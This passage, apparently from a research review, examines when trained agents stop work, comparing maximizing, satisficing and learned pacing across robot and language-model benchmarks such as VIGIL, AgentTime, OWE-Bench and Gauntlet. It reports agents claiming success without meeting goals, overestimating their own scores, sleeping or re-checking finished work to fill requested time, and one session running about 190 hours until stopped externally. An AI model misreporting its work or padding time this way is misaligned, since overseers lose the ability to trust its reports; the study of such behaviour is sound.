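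The 70% crash rate is surprising, because a true ending makes crashing look far worse than it is. Honda and colleagues found that the car's value estimates had smoothed over the sharp drop just before a crash, so the car learned only part of the penalty in the objective. Their method discounts the value after recovery by how long the recovery took. It reduced the crash rate to 3% when combined with another change that stabilizes learning, but only to 50% without that change.

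### Letting the agent say it is done

Ending rules also determine what experience an agent gets. In *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Saharia and colleagues (2020) trained agents to follow written instructions in BabyAI, a simple grid world. BabyAI normally ends an episode when the agent solves the task, but these agents were learning by imitation, without access to that success signal. The researchers therefore gave them a "done" action that ended the episode, and added the same action to the end of every expert demonstration.

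When "done" no longer ended the episode, the success rate for going to a named object fell from 99.7% to 63.8%. It fell from 99.2% to 47.3% when the instruction also identified the object by its location. The success rate for putting one object next to another fell from 99.6% to 15.9%.

Żołna and colleagues explain that ending at "done" gives the agent more episodes in the same number of steps. If a task takes 8 steps and the limit is 64, an agent that stops promptly can fit eight episodes into the time of one full-length episode. They also stopped training after 48 hours if an agent had not met their standard, so slower learning would show up as lower success. The reward may have mattered too. It came only at the end and was based on the whole run, so an agent that solved the task and then wandered would have looked less like the expert.

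Hutsebaut-Buysse, De Schepper and colleagues (2022) relaxed the rule instead. In *Structured Exploration Through Instruction Enhancement for Object Navigation*, they trained agents to find objects in a simulated seven-room home. A "done" action in the wrong place would normally have ended the episode in failure. Letting the agent use the action several times per episode made training considerably faster and more successful.

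The two results are compatible. An untrained agent that picks at random among the four actions in the navigation task chooses "done" on its fourth step, on average. Under the strict rule, it would have a 0.3% chance of lasting beyond 20 steps, and even 20 steps is little time to explore a house. BabyAI's tasks took place in a single room, so short episodes were less of a handicap.

The relaxed rule also made the test easier. On a fixed floor plan with several objects, the full system found the right one in 82% of runs when it could say "done" more than once, but in only 15% when a wrong "done" ended the run. An agent that can guess again has little reason to be sure before it stops. Adding a separate model to check each guess raised success under the strict rule to 52%.

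Pronovost and colleagues used false alarms, in which a supervisor intervened unnecessarily, to produce a similar loss of experience. Even when the algorithm treats an intervention as a cut-off, the agent doesn't see what would have happened next. When false alarms were so frequent that a successful run would have about a 99% chance of triggering one, the agent's success rate fell from 99% to 61%. When the supervisor instead missed 99% of the moments when it should have intervened, the rate fell only to 95%. The false alarms also gave the agent misleading penalties, but the researchers attribute the larger drop mainly to the lost data.

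*On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines a technique that relabels past attempts as if the agent had been aiming for whatever it achieved. Relabeling harmed performance in Hopper, a simulated robot, with a standardized effect of 2.86 when episodes could end early and 0.51 when early endings were switched off. Short failed episodes contributed disproportionately to the harm. But early endings can't be the whole cause, because two other simulated robots whose episodes never end early were among the worst affected.

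Language models also determine when their responses end, so training affects response length and response length affects training, as *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) observes. One method it describes, ThinkPrune, gives no reward to responses over a length limit and lowers the limit in each round of training. A model trained this way may stop reasoning early because longer responses received no reward, whether or not it has a standard for a good enough answer.

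None of these experiments measures satisficing, because none tests whether an agent passes up a worthwhile improvement to an acceptable solution. Once an agent had carried out a BabyAI instruction, there was nothing left to improve, and the lander's success rate treated all scores of 200 or more alike. When these agents lingered or quit, they may well have been maximizing the return as their learning algorithm calculated it, which included an unintended value for the ending.

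## What do trained agents do when a finished task stays open?

Some tests leave the task open after the agent has succeeded, and many agents then keep acting. Robots often spoil what they have just done, while language-model agents may check their work again, wait for the time to run out, or fail to report that they have finished. An agent doesn't have to be a maximizer to do any of these things.

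### Robots that reach the goal and lose it

*Setup*, the guide to ManiSkill's simulated robot tasks, tells researchers to turn on "ignore_terminations", an option that keeps test episodes running after success. The software then records separately whether the robot succeeded at any point and whether it was succeeding at the final step. If an arm puts a cube in place on step 60 and knocks it away on step 90, the episode counts as a success on the first measure but not the second. The gap between the two success rates is the share of episodes in which the robot reached the goal but had lost it by the end.

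Reaching a goal is often much easier than staying there. *Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning on Real-Robot Hardware* (2023) points out that a robot pushing a cube is much more likely to move it through the goal by accident than to stop it there. The benchmark therefore counts an episode as a success only if the cube is at the goal when the episode ends.

*ManiSkill-HAB* (Shukla, Tao and Su, 2024) reports both rates for a simulated household robot that had to pick up an object and return to a resting pose. The table covers nine objects, with 1,000 episodes each.

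| Training method | Success at any point | Success at the end | Share of successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, one policy per object | 81.8% | 73.4% | 10% |
| Reinforcement learning, one policy for all objects | 71.6% | 59.1% | 17% |
| Imitation of recorded runs | 61.1% | 59.4% | 3% |

Collisions caused nearly all of these losses. The robot fails once its total collision force passes 5,000 newtons. With one policy per object, it picked up the object and then passed that limit in 8.1% of episodes. It succeeded and then dropped the object for good in only 0.2%. The imitation policies learned from recordings of successful runs without drops or excessive collisions, which may be why they lost so few successes.

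The choice of measure can change which policy looks better. For one object, the reinforcement-learning policy trained specifically for it succeeded at some point in 81.7% of episodes, against 58.3% for imitation. When only success at the final step counted, imitation was slightly ahead, at 54.2% against 52.8%. Shukla and colleagues had selected the version of each reinforcement-learning policy to keep by its success at any point, so a version that avoided undoing its success had no advantage in the selection.

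Robots with human-like hands have similar problems. In *HandsOn*, Luo, He and colleagues (2026) tested policies that had learned to copy human demonstrations of 50 tasks and had no reward to maximize. Success could require holding a result steady as well as reaching it. The best policy trained on the whole set succeeded in only 29.1% of episodes, and one of the main points of failure was keeping a goal after reaching it.

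Other tests interrupt the robot at success, so they can't show what it would do next. In *Agent Priors-guided Policy Learning* (2026), robots were supposed to keep the goal met for 300 steps, but the control software interrupted them on the first step that met it. All 173 successful episodes directed by a high-level AI agent ended this way, so the paper warns that the results don't isolate the agent's ability to stop unaided. In one example, the software recorded a success while a block was still falling at about 1.7 meters per second.

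### One model with three ways to finish

An older experiment separated what an agent has learned from how it uses that learning after reaching a goal. In *Planning from Pixels Using Inverse Dynamics Models*, Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2020) trained an agent called GLAMOR to work out which actions would lead to a goal shown in a picture. In one test, the agent controlled a cart that balances a pole and had to match the positions in the picture.

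Paster and colleagues gave the same trained model three planning procedures. In the first, the agent could end the episode itself when it reached the goal. In the second, it planned to be at the goal on the final step. In the third, it repeatedly took what looked like the shortest path to the goal until time ran out. The success rate was highest with the first procedure and lowest with the third.

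The first was the easiest because the cart only had to pass through the right position. The other two needed the cart there at a set time, and planning for that time worked better than repeatedly heading for the goal. The learned model was identical, so missing knowledge can't explain the third procedure's poor result. An agent that overshoots a goal and turns back may simply be using a procedure for reaching the goal quickly in a task that requires more than reaching it.

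### Finishing the task without reporting it

Robots can undo a finished task through clumsiness, but language-model agents sometimes leave the task finished and still don't stop. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Done, But Not Sure* with a test called VIGIL. They ran 20 models that can interpret images through 1,000 episodes each in simulated houses. The simplest tasks were to click on a named object or say whether something was open or closed. Harder tasks involved finding, opening or moving an object.

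At each step, the model saw only the current view from the robot's position and a text record of up to 20 earlier turns. It got no feedback on whether an action had worked or whether the task was complete. To finish, it had to report a status, such as "success", "fail" or "open". The step limit ranged from 5 for the simplest tasks to 40 for the hardest, and a model that reached the limit without reporting failed the episode.

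Chen and colleagues scored separately whether the goal was met at the end and whether the model had reported correctly, which gave them four categories. In "missed execution", the model doesn't complete the task. In "post-attainment drift", it completes the task but carries on without reporting until its steps run out. In "unsupported commitment", it submits a report the facts don't support. In "verified success", it completes the task and reports correctly.

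Two models that completed tasks about equally often differed widely in how often they closed them with a correct report. ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.8 met the goal in 40.4% of episodes and also reported correctly in 37.1%. The open-weight model InternVL3.5-38B met the goal in 39.9% but reported correctly in only 17.4%. The table gives the number of episodes, out of 1,000, for these two and four other models.

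| Model | Goal met | Goal met and correct report | Goal met but no report | Claimed success without meeting the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 577 | 564 | 4 | 225 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 404 | 371 | 17 | 353 |
| GPT-5.4 | 292 | 247 | 4 | 302 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 252 | 211 | 15 | 650 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 392 | 189 | 166 | 153 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 399 | 174 | 201 | 49 |

InternVL kept acting after meeting the goal in about half of the episodes in which it met it. Most of these extra actions were movements around the house. When models correctly reported that they had finished, they did so within two steps of meeting the goal on average. The main problem was therefore that some models never reported finishing, rather than that they reported late.

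These counts probably understate how often models continued after success. For most tasks, the first score depends on the state of the house at the end, so a model that walked up to an object as instructed and then walked away would count as never completing the task.

Stopping soon after success isn't good evidence that a model noticed the success, either. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, almost always reported success after meeting the goal, but it also claimed success in 87% of the episodes where it had not met the goal. In 88% of those false claims, it had made no measurable progress. Such a model stops soon after succeeding because it tends to stop whether or not it has met the goal, whereas a satisficer has to judge whether its solution is good enough.

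### Why InternVL kept going

Forgetting probably doesn't explain InternVL's drift. In the simplest task, the model had five steps to click on a visible object and report. InternVL clicked on the right object in 79.2% of these episodes, but it both clicked and reported correctly in only 16.0%. Gemini did both in 92.0%.

Excessive caution doesn't explain much either. The standard instructions warned models not to claim success just because a result looked plausible. When Chen and colleagues removed these warnings, InternVL still ran out of steps without reporting in 68.2% of all episodes, compared with 66.1% before.

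They also told models when something had blocked their path or an object was too far away to use. Gemini's verified success rate rose by 13 percentage points. InternVL ran into obstacles less often, but its success rate rose by only 1.5 points, and it failed to report at about the same rate as before. So trouble moving around was not the main reason InternVL didn't finish.

Chen and colleagues recalculated the scores as if each model had reported "success" at the end of every episode. InternVL's score rose from 17.4% to 29.1%, even though "success" is always the wrong answer when the task is to say whether something is open or closed. Of the ten models they analyzed this way, only InternVL and Qwen3-VL-32B scored higher under this rule. The recalculation doesn't show whether the models could have chosen the right moment to stop, because it changes only the final report.

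An agent that maximized its VIGIL score and detected that it had finished would report at once, since continuing could only put that score at risk. If it was uncertain, it might look around first, much as Song and colleagues' software agents kept testing repairs that already worked. The system prompt didn't include the step limit, so even a maximizer might wait too long. But InternVL lost so many points by drifting that its behavior is hard to see as any kind of successful maximizing. Chen and colleagues caution that their test can't identify the internal cause, and that requiring a report may itself produce failures that a simple stop button would not.

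### Agents told to fill the time

VIGIL models had no instruction to continue after success. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) gave agents such an instruction in *AgentTime*. They took 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks, including science questions, coding and office work, and asked agents to work on each task "for a full" number of minutes or hours and complete it as well as they could.

Each agent tried each task three times, with a different requested duration each time. The longest request was typically 16 times the shortest. The agent could finish earlier or later than requested, up to a hidden cutoff at twice the longest request. The main agents were Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, each running in its developer's coding software.

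| Agent | Runs within 5% of the requested time | Increase in runtime when the request was 16 times longer | Tasks with the same score at the shortest and longest requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 4% | 1.9 times | 62% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 5.0 times | 63% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 12.1 times | 64% |

Astra worked for close to the requested time, while Fable mostly took as long as the task seemed to need. When asked to work for the longest period set for each task, Fable stopped early 89% of the time, typically after about 30% of that period. The difference persisted when the researchers ran Fable in OpenAI's software and Astra in Anthropic's, so it came mainly from the models.

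An agent could finish on time without working until the end. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko read the transcripts of on-time runs on tasks other than question answering. They classed an agent as working if its result changed in the last fifth of the run or a job the task needed was still running. Fable had only four such runs and was working in all of them. Of Astra's 49, it was working in 11 and re-checking earlier work in 24. In the other 14, it had run a command to wait after appearing to finish. Sol did this in 3 of its 13.

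In a wider set of 158 classifiable Astra runs, which included question answering, the agent slept in 14 and re-checked its work in 74. Fable also filled the time left after finishing. On one science question with a requested time of 75 seconds, it had an answer after about 20 seconds, then kept checking the clock until the 75 seconds had passed.

A sleeping agent uses the time as requested, but it has stopped working on the solution while its session is still open. Many of the runs that the researchers read came from benchmarks that score a task only as right or wrong. If Astra already had a correct solution on those benchmarks, more work could not have raised its score, so either a maximizer or a satisficer could have slept.

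Re-checking is harder to interpret because it can be useful even if it changes nothing. An agent that isn't sure of its answer may gain by testing it, and it can't know whether the test was necessary until it sees the result. But Astra had also been told to keep working, and checking finished work is an easy way to comply.

The additional time usually didn't change the score. The longest request produced a higher score than the shortest on 23% to 25% of tasks, depending on the agent, and a lower score on roughly one task in eight. Each agent ran only once at each duration, so some of these changes must be due to chance.

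One large improvement came on a computer-use task from the OSWorld 2.0 benchmark, where Fable scored 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100% when asked to work for 60. The benchmark gives partial credit but counts only 100% as a pass, so the shorter run had not reached an acceptable solution by the benchmark's standard. The agent may have wrongly believed it was finished, or it may have taken the 15-minute request as a reason to stop early. The longer run shows that the agent could do better, but not that it knowingly settled for less in the shorter one.

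Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also warn against treating early returns or sleeping as attempts to evade monitoring. They suggest that training on instructions about duration could teach agents to control their runtime. An agent trained this way might stay active because it had learned to follow such instructions, regardless of what it would do without one.

### What continued activity says about an agent's aims

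An agent that keeps improving a solution it knows is acceptable looks more like a maximizer than one that wanders around a house, but it could still be satisficing with a higher standard. In the ten-attempt task, an agent with an aspiration level of 0.8 would continue after a passing score of 0.72 and stop at 0.83. An agent that maximized quality would use all ten attempts.

Some maximizers would also stop, since a binary reward can't increase after a pass. Continuing is therefore evidence that the agent is maximizing an objective that can still increase after success.

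The strength of that evidence depends on how often agents continue for other reasons. Suppose an agent that maximizes quality always continues after success. If other agents continue half the time, as InternVL did in VIGIL, then seeing an agent continue only doubles the odds that it maximizes quality. If they continue as rarely as Gemini did, in 4 of 577 episodes, seeing it multiplies the odds by about 144. These rates come from household tasks and might be quite different in software work, so a researcher would need to measure them for the task being studied.

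If every training episode ended at success, what an agent does afterward may also be mostly a side effect of what it learned in other situations. A robot that keeps reaching for an object it already holds might be repeating the movement that training rewarded most often.

To separate these explanations, researchers could tell the agent that it had passed, which would rule out the possibility that it kept working because it hadn't noticed. They would also have to avoid asking it to fill the time. A better solution would have to earn more of whatever reward the agent had learned to pursue, and its training must have included choices about whether to continue after a pass. VIGIL gave agents no sign of success, and AgentTime asked them to keep going, so neither meets all of these conditions.

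## When do agents stop if nothing tells them the work is good enough?

An agent that had finished a VIGIL task had nothing left to improve. Other tests score the quality of the work and let the agent decide when to stop, with no signal that it has succeeded. An agent that stops early in these tests may miss a better score, so its stopping point is better evidence of whether it maximizes quality.

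A quality maximizer, a satisficer with a fixed aspiration level and an agent that has only learned when to stop should respond differently to a new time limit. Suppose t hours of work produce a solution of quality 1 − e^(−t/4), which rises quickly at first and then more slowly. If taking longer carries no penalty, the maximizer works until the limit. The satisficer stops when quality reaches its aspiration level, here 0.5. The third agent has no standard for quality and has learned to stop after 60% of whatever time it has. The last column shows a harder task, in which quality rises half as fast.

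| Agent | Four-hour limit | Eight-hour limit | Eight-hour limit, harder task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality maximizer | 4 hours, quality 0.63 | 8 hours, quality 0.86 | 8 hours, quality 0.63 |
| Satisficer, aspiration level 0.5 | 2.8 hours, quality 0.50 | 2.8 hours, quality 0.50 | 5.5 hours, quality 0.50 |
| Pacing habit | 2.4 hours, quality 0.45 | 4.8 hours, quality 0.70 | 4.8 hours, quality 0.45 |

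Doubling the time limit doesn't change when the satisficer stops, and making the task harder doesn't change when the pacing agent stops. Real agents won't follow these patterns as closely. A satisficer with an aspiration level of 0.9 would need more than nine hours to reach it, so it would work until either limit, like a maximizer. A maximizer may stop early if it sees no way to improve its work, and any of these agents may misjudge how good its work is.

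### Engineering without a pass mark

*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 26 engineering tasks, such as designing an electric aircraft, speeding up a database and forecasting storm surges, with time limits of 4 to 18 hours. Each score measures how fast, cheap or accurate the solution is on cases the agent cannot see. The starting solution scores 0%, and 100% is an estimate of the best attainable result, with no pass mark in between.

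Fourteen models attempted each task eight times. The best model, Claude Fable 5.2, averaged 54.6%, so agents usually had plenty of room to improve. Yet 91% of the runs ended because the agent submitted its final work, and 59% ended with more than 10% of the allotted time remaining.

Cole and colleagues then gave six of the models shorter limits, down to 1/128 of the full time, which is less than four minutes on an eight-hour task. The table shows three of the eight limits. Some shares exceed 100% because the software checked the time only between an agent's turns.

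| Model | Share of limit used: 1/128 | 1/8 | Full | Average score: 1/128 | 1/8 | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 106% | 100% | 95% | 8.1% | 27.6% | 44.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 106% | 100% | 95% | 6.7% | 26.6% | 41.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 88% | 85% | 86% | 2.9% | 22.1% | 54.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 60% | 70% | 75% | 2.3% | 14.4% | 41.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 103% | 86% | 74% | 0.4% | 5.0% | 11.8% |
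| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 92% | 74% | 56% | 1.1% | 6.6% | 12.4% |

The two GPT models used nearly all of every time limit. A quality maximizer would do this, but so would a satisficer that couldn't reach its aspiration level, or an agent that had learned to fill its time. Their scores rose by roughly 5 points with each doubling of the limit, so they used the extra time better than Astra did in the AgentTime runs where it slept or re-checked finished work. But an average gain over a whole doubling doesn't show how much the last few minutes before a deadline raised the score.

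Fable used 82% to 88% of every time limit, and Opus used 60% to 75%. A fixed aspiration level can't explain this. On an eight-hour task, Opus's shares come to about two minutes under the shortest limit and six hours under the full one. If Opus had stopped at the first solution that met a constant standard, it would not have stopped at an average of 2.3% under the shortest limit and continued to 41.6% under the full one. The limit almost never cut Opus off, so it nearly always stopped on its own.

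GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, two models from Chinese companies, used a smaller share of the time limit as it grew. We would expect a decrease if the agents had a fixed aspiration level, because an agent with more time reaches its standard on more tasks. But their scores averaged only about 12% at the full limit, so their standards would have to be low or their judgment of their own work poor.

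Agents may well misjudge their own work. When Cole and colleagues asked the models to forecast the hidden scores of their own runs, all fourteen guessed too high, by 21 points on average. An agent with a demanding standard could therefore stop well short of it, and a maximizer could stop well short of the maximum. In a task that involved compressing a record of database changes, Opus stopped about an hour early because it believed that little was left to gain. It had not tested its solution on larger, unfamiliar data.

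### More time, even if the agent doesn't use it

The strongest evidence of pacing comes from the aircraft task. Cole and colleagues ran Opus 48 times with an eight-hour limit and 96 times with a four-hour limit, changing nothing else. The eight-hour runs scored 14.3 points higher on average, yet 38 of the 48 finished within four hours. No run under either limit used all its time, and with the four-hour limit Opus typically stopped after 1.1 hours.

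The ten runs that lasted longer than four hours can't plausibly account for the difference. If the other 38 had scored no better than the four-hour runs, those ten would have had to score about 69 points above the four-hour average, which would put them close to the ceiling. Only one of the 112 aircraft designs in the main comparison, made by Fable, reached the ceiling.

The limit affected how quickly Opus used up its test flights. Each run allowed twelve simulator flights. Opus used all twelve every time and usually submitted its design 15 to 20 minutes after the last one. In one run it wrote that it had about three hours left but that further changes "would be hard to validate" without flights. A quality maximizer might reasonably stop there too, since an untested change could make the aircraft worse.

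But a maximizer would have less reason to use the flights so quickly. The twelfth flight typically came 51 minutes into a four-hour run and 79 minutes into an eight-hour run, so the slower schedule would have fitted easily into four hours. In the four-hour runs, Opus therefore missed a better score that it usually had time to reach. This fits neither a well-informed maximizer, which would have taken the slower schedule, nor a satisficer with a fixed standard, which would have stopped at the same quality under both limits. Opus may not have known it was giving anything up, since it may have expected the faster schedule to work just as well.

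Opus worked for 8.9 hours on average with a sixteen-hour limit, compared with 2.5 hours with an eight-hour limit, and scored 10.8 points higher. It also spaced its flights about four times as far apart and kept working for 2.6 hours after the last one. The effect was similar in storm-surge forecasting, where Opus worked for 3.4 hours with an eight-hour limit and 2.3 hours with a four-hour limit, and scored 7.1 points higher with the longer limit. However, 40 of the 48 runs with the longer limit finished within four hours.

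Cole and colleagues also read the records of 720 Opus runs across five tasks. On the four tasks other than aircraft design, Opus checked its deadline in its first or second step and stopped when it judged that too little time remained for another change and a full check, as a careful maximizer might. Halving the time limit reduced the time Opus left unused to between 60% and 67% of its former length, as would happen if between a fifth and a third of the original unused time were fixed and the rest grew in proportion to the limit. The unused time would have stayed the same if Opus were only reserving enough for a change and a check, and would have halved if Opus simply used a constant share of its time. The need for a final check explains some of the unused time, but pacing seems to explain more.

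Using the remaining time would not always have improved the work much. On two tasks, designing concrete buildings and arranging a program's functions in memory, scores rose by about 9 points in the second quarter of a full-length run and by 2 in the last. When a new run of the same model worked on the finished result for another hour, the score rose by only half a point, which could be due to chance. The new run had no memory of the earlier one, so an uninterrupted extra hour might have added more. Still, a maximizer with even a slight reason to save time could have stopped early on these tasks.

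GLM-5.3 did not respond to the time limit in the same way. On the aircraft task it worked for about 1.6 hours whether it had eight hours or sixteen, and its scores hardly differed. A fixed aspiration level predicts this, but a fixed routine explains it equally well, because GLM also flew its twelve test flights at the same pace under both limits and stopped about 16 minutes after the last one. Its average reward was about 0.15 on the task's own scale, lower than the 0.227 that the unmodified starting design earns, so unless GLM badly misjudged its designs, it was not working until it found a good one.

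### Building game programs with no stated limit

Opus could pace itself because it was given a deadline. *Compiled Agency* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) describes a test called Gauntlet that gives agents no time limit or budget to plan around. The agent receives a description of a game, an interface to it and an empty file, and must write a program that can play without further help from the model. The agent is told that an exam on unseen versions of the game will follow, and the exam tests whatever is in the file when the session ends. The games include an unpublished dungeon-exploration game, StarCraft II and Civilization.

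Huang and Xiao call a session saturated once the agent has seen a result showing that its program solves the task. In the dungeon game, the program has to clear at least 95% of a batch of the agent's own tests. In StarCraft II, it has to win full games in a row. Most sessions never reached saturation, including 91% of those in the dungeon game.

In unsaturated sessions, the amount of transcript before an agent stopped depended mainly on the model. The researchers measured this amount in tokens (short pieces of text) and counted only text that was new to the model. Their estimates range from 102,000 tokens for Claude Haiku 4.5 to about 1.3 million for GPT-5.6 Sol. For six of the seven models compared across several games, the typical amounts in different games were within a factor of 1.15 of each other. Individual sessions with the same model and game varied more, by a factor of two or three.

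Saturated sessions ended earlier, after some further polishing. The researchers combined the two patterns in one rule. If the agent solves the task after T tokens and spends another w on wrapping up, and B is its model's usual amount, then it stops after

$$\min(T + w,\; B)$$

tokens. Suppose that B is 500,000 and w is 50,000. The agent stops at 150,000 tokens if it solves the game at 100,000, and at 500,000 if it never solves it. This rule predicted new stops better than B alone for seven of ten models, although the researchers devised it after seeing the data.

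The unsaturated stops are hard to reconcile with a fixed aspiration level, because a satisficer with no deadline should keep searching until it finds an acceptable solution. Its aspiration might fall as it fails, as Simon suggested, but then we would expect it to stop sooner in some games than in others, depending on how the search was going. The game made little difference to when the agents stopped.

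A quality maximizer would stop when it expected too little further improvement to justify the effort. Improvement did slow in the dungeon game, where programs by the newest models typically reached nine-tenths of their final score within the first quarter to two-fifths of a session, and later changes mostly regained points that earlier changes had lost. But diminishing returns don't seem to determine when agents stop, because recent progress would then help to predict it, and Huang and Xiao found that no visible sign of progress improved on their prediction. A learned habit of working for a certain length fits better, though they present B as a way of predicting stops, not as a mechanism inside the model.

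Most of the stops came before the models ran out of memory. The software compresses a conversation when it gets too long, but only 38 of the 330 stops that the researchers plotted came from sessions where this had happened. Sessions that passed that point could last far longer than usual. GPT-5.6 Sol's Civilization sessions produced up to sixteen times its usual amount of transcript. One continued for about 190 hours until an outside intervention ended it, and its program won none of the 16 exam games. Each developer's models ran in that developer's own coding software, which may explain some of the differences between models. In OWE-Bench, all the models used the same software.

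Once agents had solved a game, they kept working on it for longer when there was more left to gain, and they almost never stopped right after a failed test. A maximizer would behave this way, but a satisficer might also confirm its success before stopping. Much of the confirmation seems to have been routine. For seven of the nine models other than Astra, the last test usually retested an unchanged program, mostly on versions of the game that the agent had already tried.

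GPT-6 Astra differed because it solved its games before any usual limit could show. All 14 sessions it ended itself were saturated. In the dungeon game, it finished within about an hour, and its programs cleared 97.9% of the exam. Whenever a batch of tests failed, it changed the program and tested again. It never worked on an unsolved game long enough to give up, so nobody can estimate its usual amount of transcript from these sessions.

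In OWE-Bench, by contrast, Astra rarely came near the ceiling and used nearly all its time. Both results fit an agent that works until its own tests show that the task is solved or until time runs out. A maximizer whose score had a ceiling would do that, and so would a satisficer with a strict standard. Passing its own tests didn't guarantee a good result. The three programs Astra wrote for the hardest built-in opponent in StarCraft II won 16, 5 and 12 of their 16 exam games.

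### Budgets left unspent

Open-ended research gives an agent even less guidance about when to stop. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) separately gave Claude Opus 4.8 the main questions of two unpublished papers. Its goal was to write a paper worthy of a leading AI conference. The agent had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and separate credits for running experiments. It could check its remaining budgets at any time, and the researchers encouraged it to use them.

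One run used just over a third of the $3,000 budget and the other about 40%. Researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had good reason to expect this, because their own AI reviewer had not accepted a draft in fifteen rounds of revision. One agent still declared its paper complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection.

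If the aspiration level was a paper that the reviewer would accept, a satisficer should have continued. But both agents gave up their boldest aims within ten hours. When reviewers criticized the research, the agents narrowed their claims and added caveats instead of rethinking the design. This looks more like Simon's falling aspiration level than the other patterns do, in that the agent accepted a modest negative result after failing to find a positive one.

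A quality maximizer might also stop if it thought that more revision was pointless, but it would first consider starting again. One agent rejected six approaches in its first fourteen hours and then never changed direction, although it had about 110 hours left. After the other agent reported its paper complete, the researchers gave it an extra day. It could evidently still think of something to try, because it spent nine hours testing a new method, which failed.

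Kirgis and colleagues suspect that agents don't understand how much they can do in a few hours because they learn from text by people who work much more slowly. They disagree among themselves about what caused the agents' other failures, such as not finding new approaches, and two runs are too few to tell who is right.

In a repeat of one project, by contrast, GPT-5.6 Sol used up its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. But in this version the software restarted the agent whenever it stopped with budget remaining, so the spending doesn't show that Sol would have continued by itself.

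Other evaluators have intervened in a similar way. Kirgis and colleagues point to PostTrainBench, in which agents try to improve small language models within a fixed time and are scored on the models they produce. According to a note on its leaderboard, someone manually told GPT-5.5 to continue whenever it stopped early. Without that note, a reader might take a full-length run as evidence that GPT-5.5 works to the limit on its own. The later GPT models in OWE-Bench worked to the limit without such prompting, which suggests that stopping behavior can change between model generations, although the two tests also differ in other ways.

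An agent may also leave much of its budget unused because of a simple mistake. In *Agent in a Bottle*, Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues (2026) gave agents 5 million tokens to process millions of items, such as product listings. This was far too few to read the items one by one, so the agents had to build a method that used fewer tokens. They ended 39 of the 60 runs themselves. In one of these, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite opened the input file with a tool that displayed only the first 49 lines and a warning that there were more. The agent concluded that there were 49 items, answered those and finished with about 4.95 million tokens left. A maximizer with the same false belief would also have stopped, so the unused budget doesn't show that the agent was satisficing.

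The other 21 runs reached the token limit, eight of them before delivering a complete set of answers. In one of those eight, the agent had noted that it should watch its budget, then started a program that used up the rest. Working until the budget is gone can produce a worse result than stopping early, so it is not good evidence that an agent is maximizing successfully either.

### Budgets spent for little gain

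Some agents use extra time without benefiting from it. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) had agents answer factual questions with a search tool that the researchers could make fail, so that it returned text about something else. Each answer was either right or wrong, but the agents got no signal of whether they had found enough information to answer.

The models whose judgments the researchers recorded called a failing tool's results useless at least 97% of the time. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents answered on at most 7% of the questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached that point on 284 questions and answered only one. When the software forced it to answer at that point, it got 114 right.

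In the main version, the agents could take eight actions but weren't told this. When the researchers stated the limit, three small open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered more often, but mostly on the last action. When the researchers doubled the limit, the models mostly answered on the sixteenth action instead of the eighth, used the failing tool about twice as much, and were no more successful.

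A maximizer with accurate beliefs would have answered sooner. For these small models, answering after five useless results succeeded 15% to 17% of the time, while continuing succeeded at most 7% of the time. Mistaken beliefs don't fully explain the delay, because one of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, answered at only 32 of the 595 points where it rated answering as the better choice. A satisficer that required evidence before answering and an agent that habitually used every available step would both keep searching until any deadline, so the result counts against maximizing but doesn't distinguish between these two explanations. It also may not apply to larger models, because the researchers doubled the limit only for the small ones.

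Zhang and colleagues also tested whether agents stop because of the evidence or because of the number of steps taken. They compared runs at the same step, some in which every result so far had seemed useless and others in which an earlier result had seemed useful. An agent that went only by the number of steps would answer equally often in both, while one that gave up on a failing tool would answer more often after only useless results. Without special instructions, the four open-weight models in this comparison answered 2 to 11 percentage points less often after only useless results. When the software required an answer after five useless results in a row, the rate was instead 33 to 37 points higher in those runs.

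An agent can also use its whole budget but search in the wrong places. In *Failing to Explore*, JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) gave language models a fixed number of guesses in three search games and told them to maximize their score. Only the best guess counted, as in the version of the ten-attempt task that rewards the best result. In one game, the model looked for the highest point of a hidden curve with many moderate peaks and one tall, narrow one. Models often found a moderate peak early and spent most of their remaining guesses near it.

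In another game, the models explored a branching tree in which some branches offered good rewards early but little later. GPT-5 earned 58% of the maximum with 36 guesses and 77% with 60. A very simple program that kept sampling different branches earned 94% and 97%. The smaller model Qwen3-8B improved only from 64% to 68% with the extra guesses. Dividing the same number of guesses among several runs and keeping the best result helped, probably because each run started its search over.

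The models concentrated on an early find, which resembles taking the first acceptable option, but they kept trying to improve on it. A satisficer in Simon's sense would have stopped. These models were more like maximizers that explored badly, though someone could easily take a low final score as a sign that they had settled for less.

### What training may have taught these agents

The developers of most of these models have published little about the rewards they used in training, so we don't know whether Opus, for example, gave up anything it had learned to pursue when it stopped work on an aircraft after an hour. Its training may have rewarded solutions only for passing, or penalized extra work.

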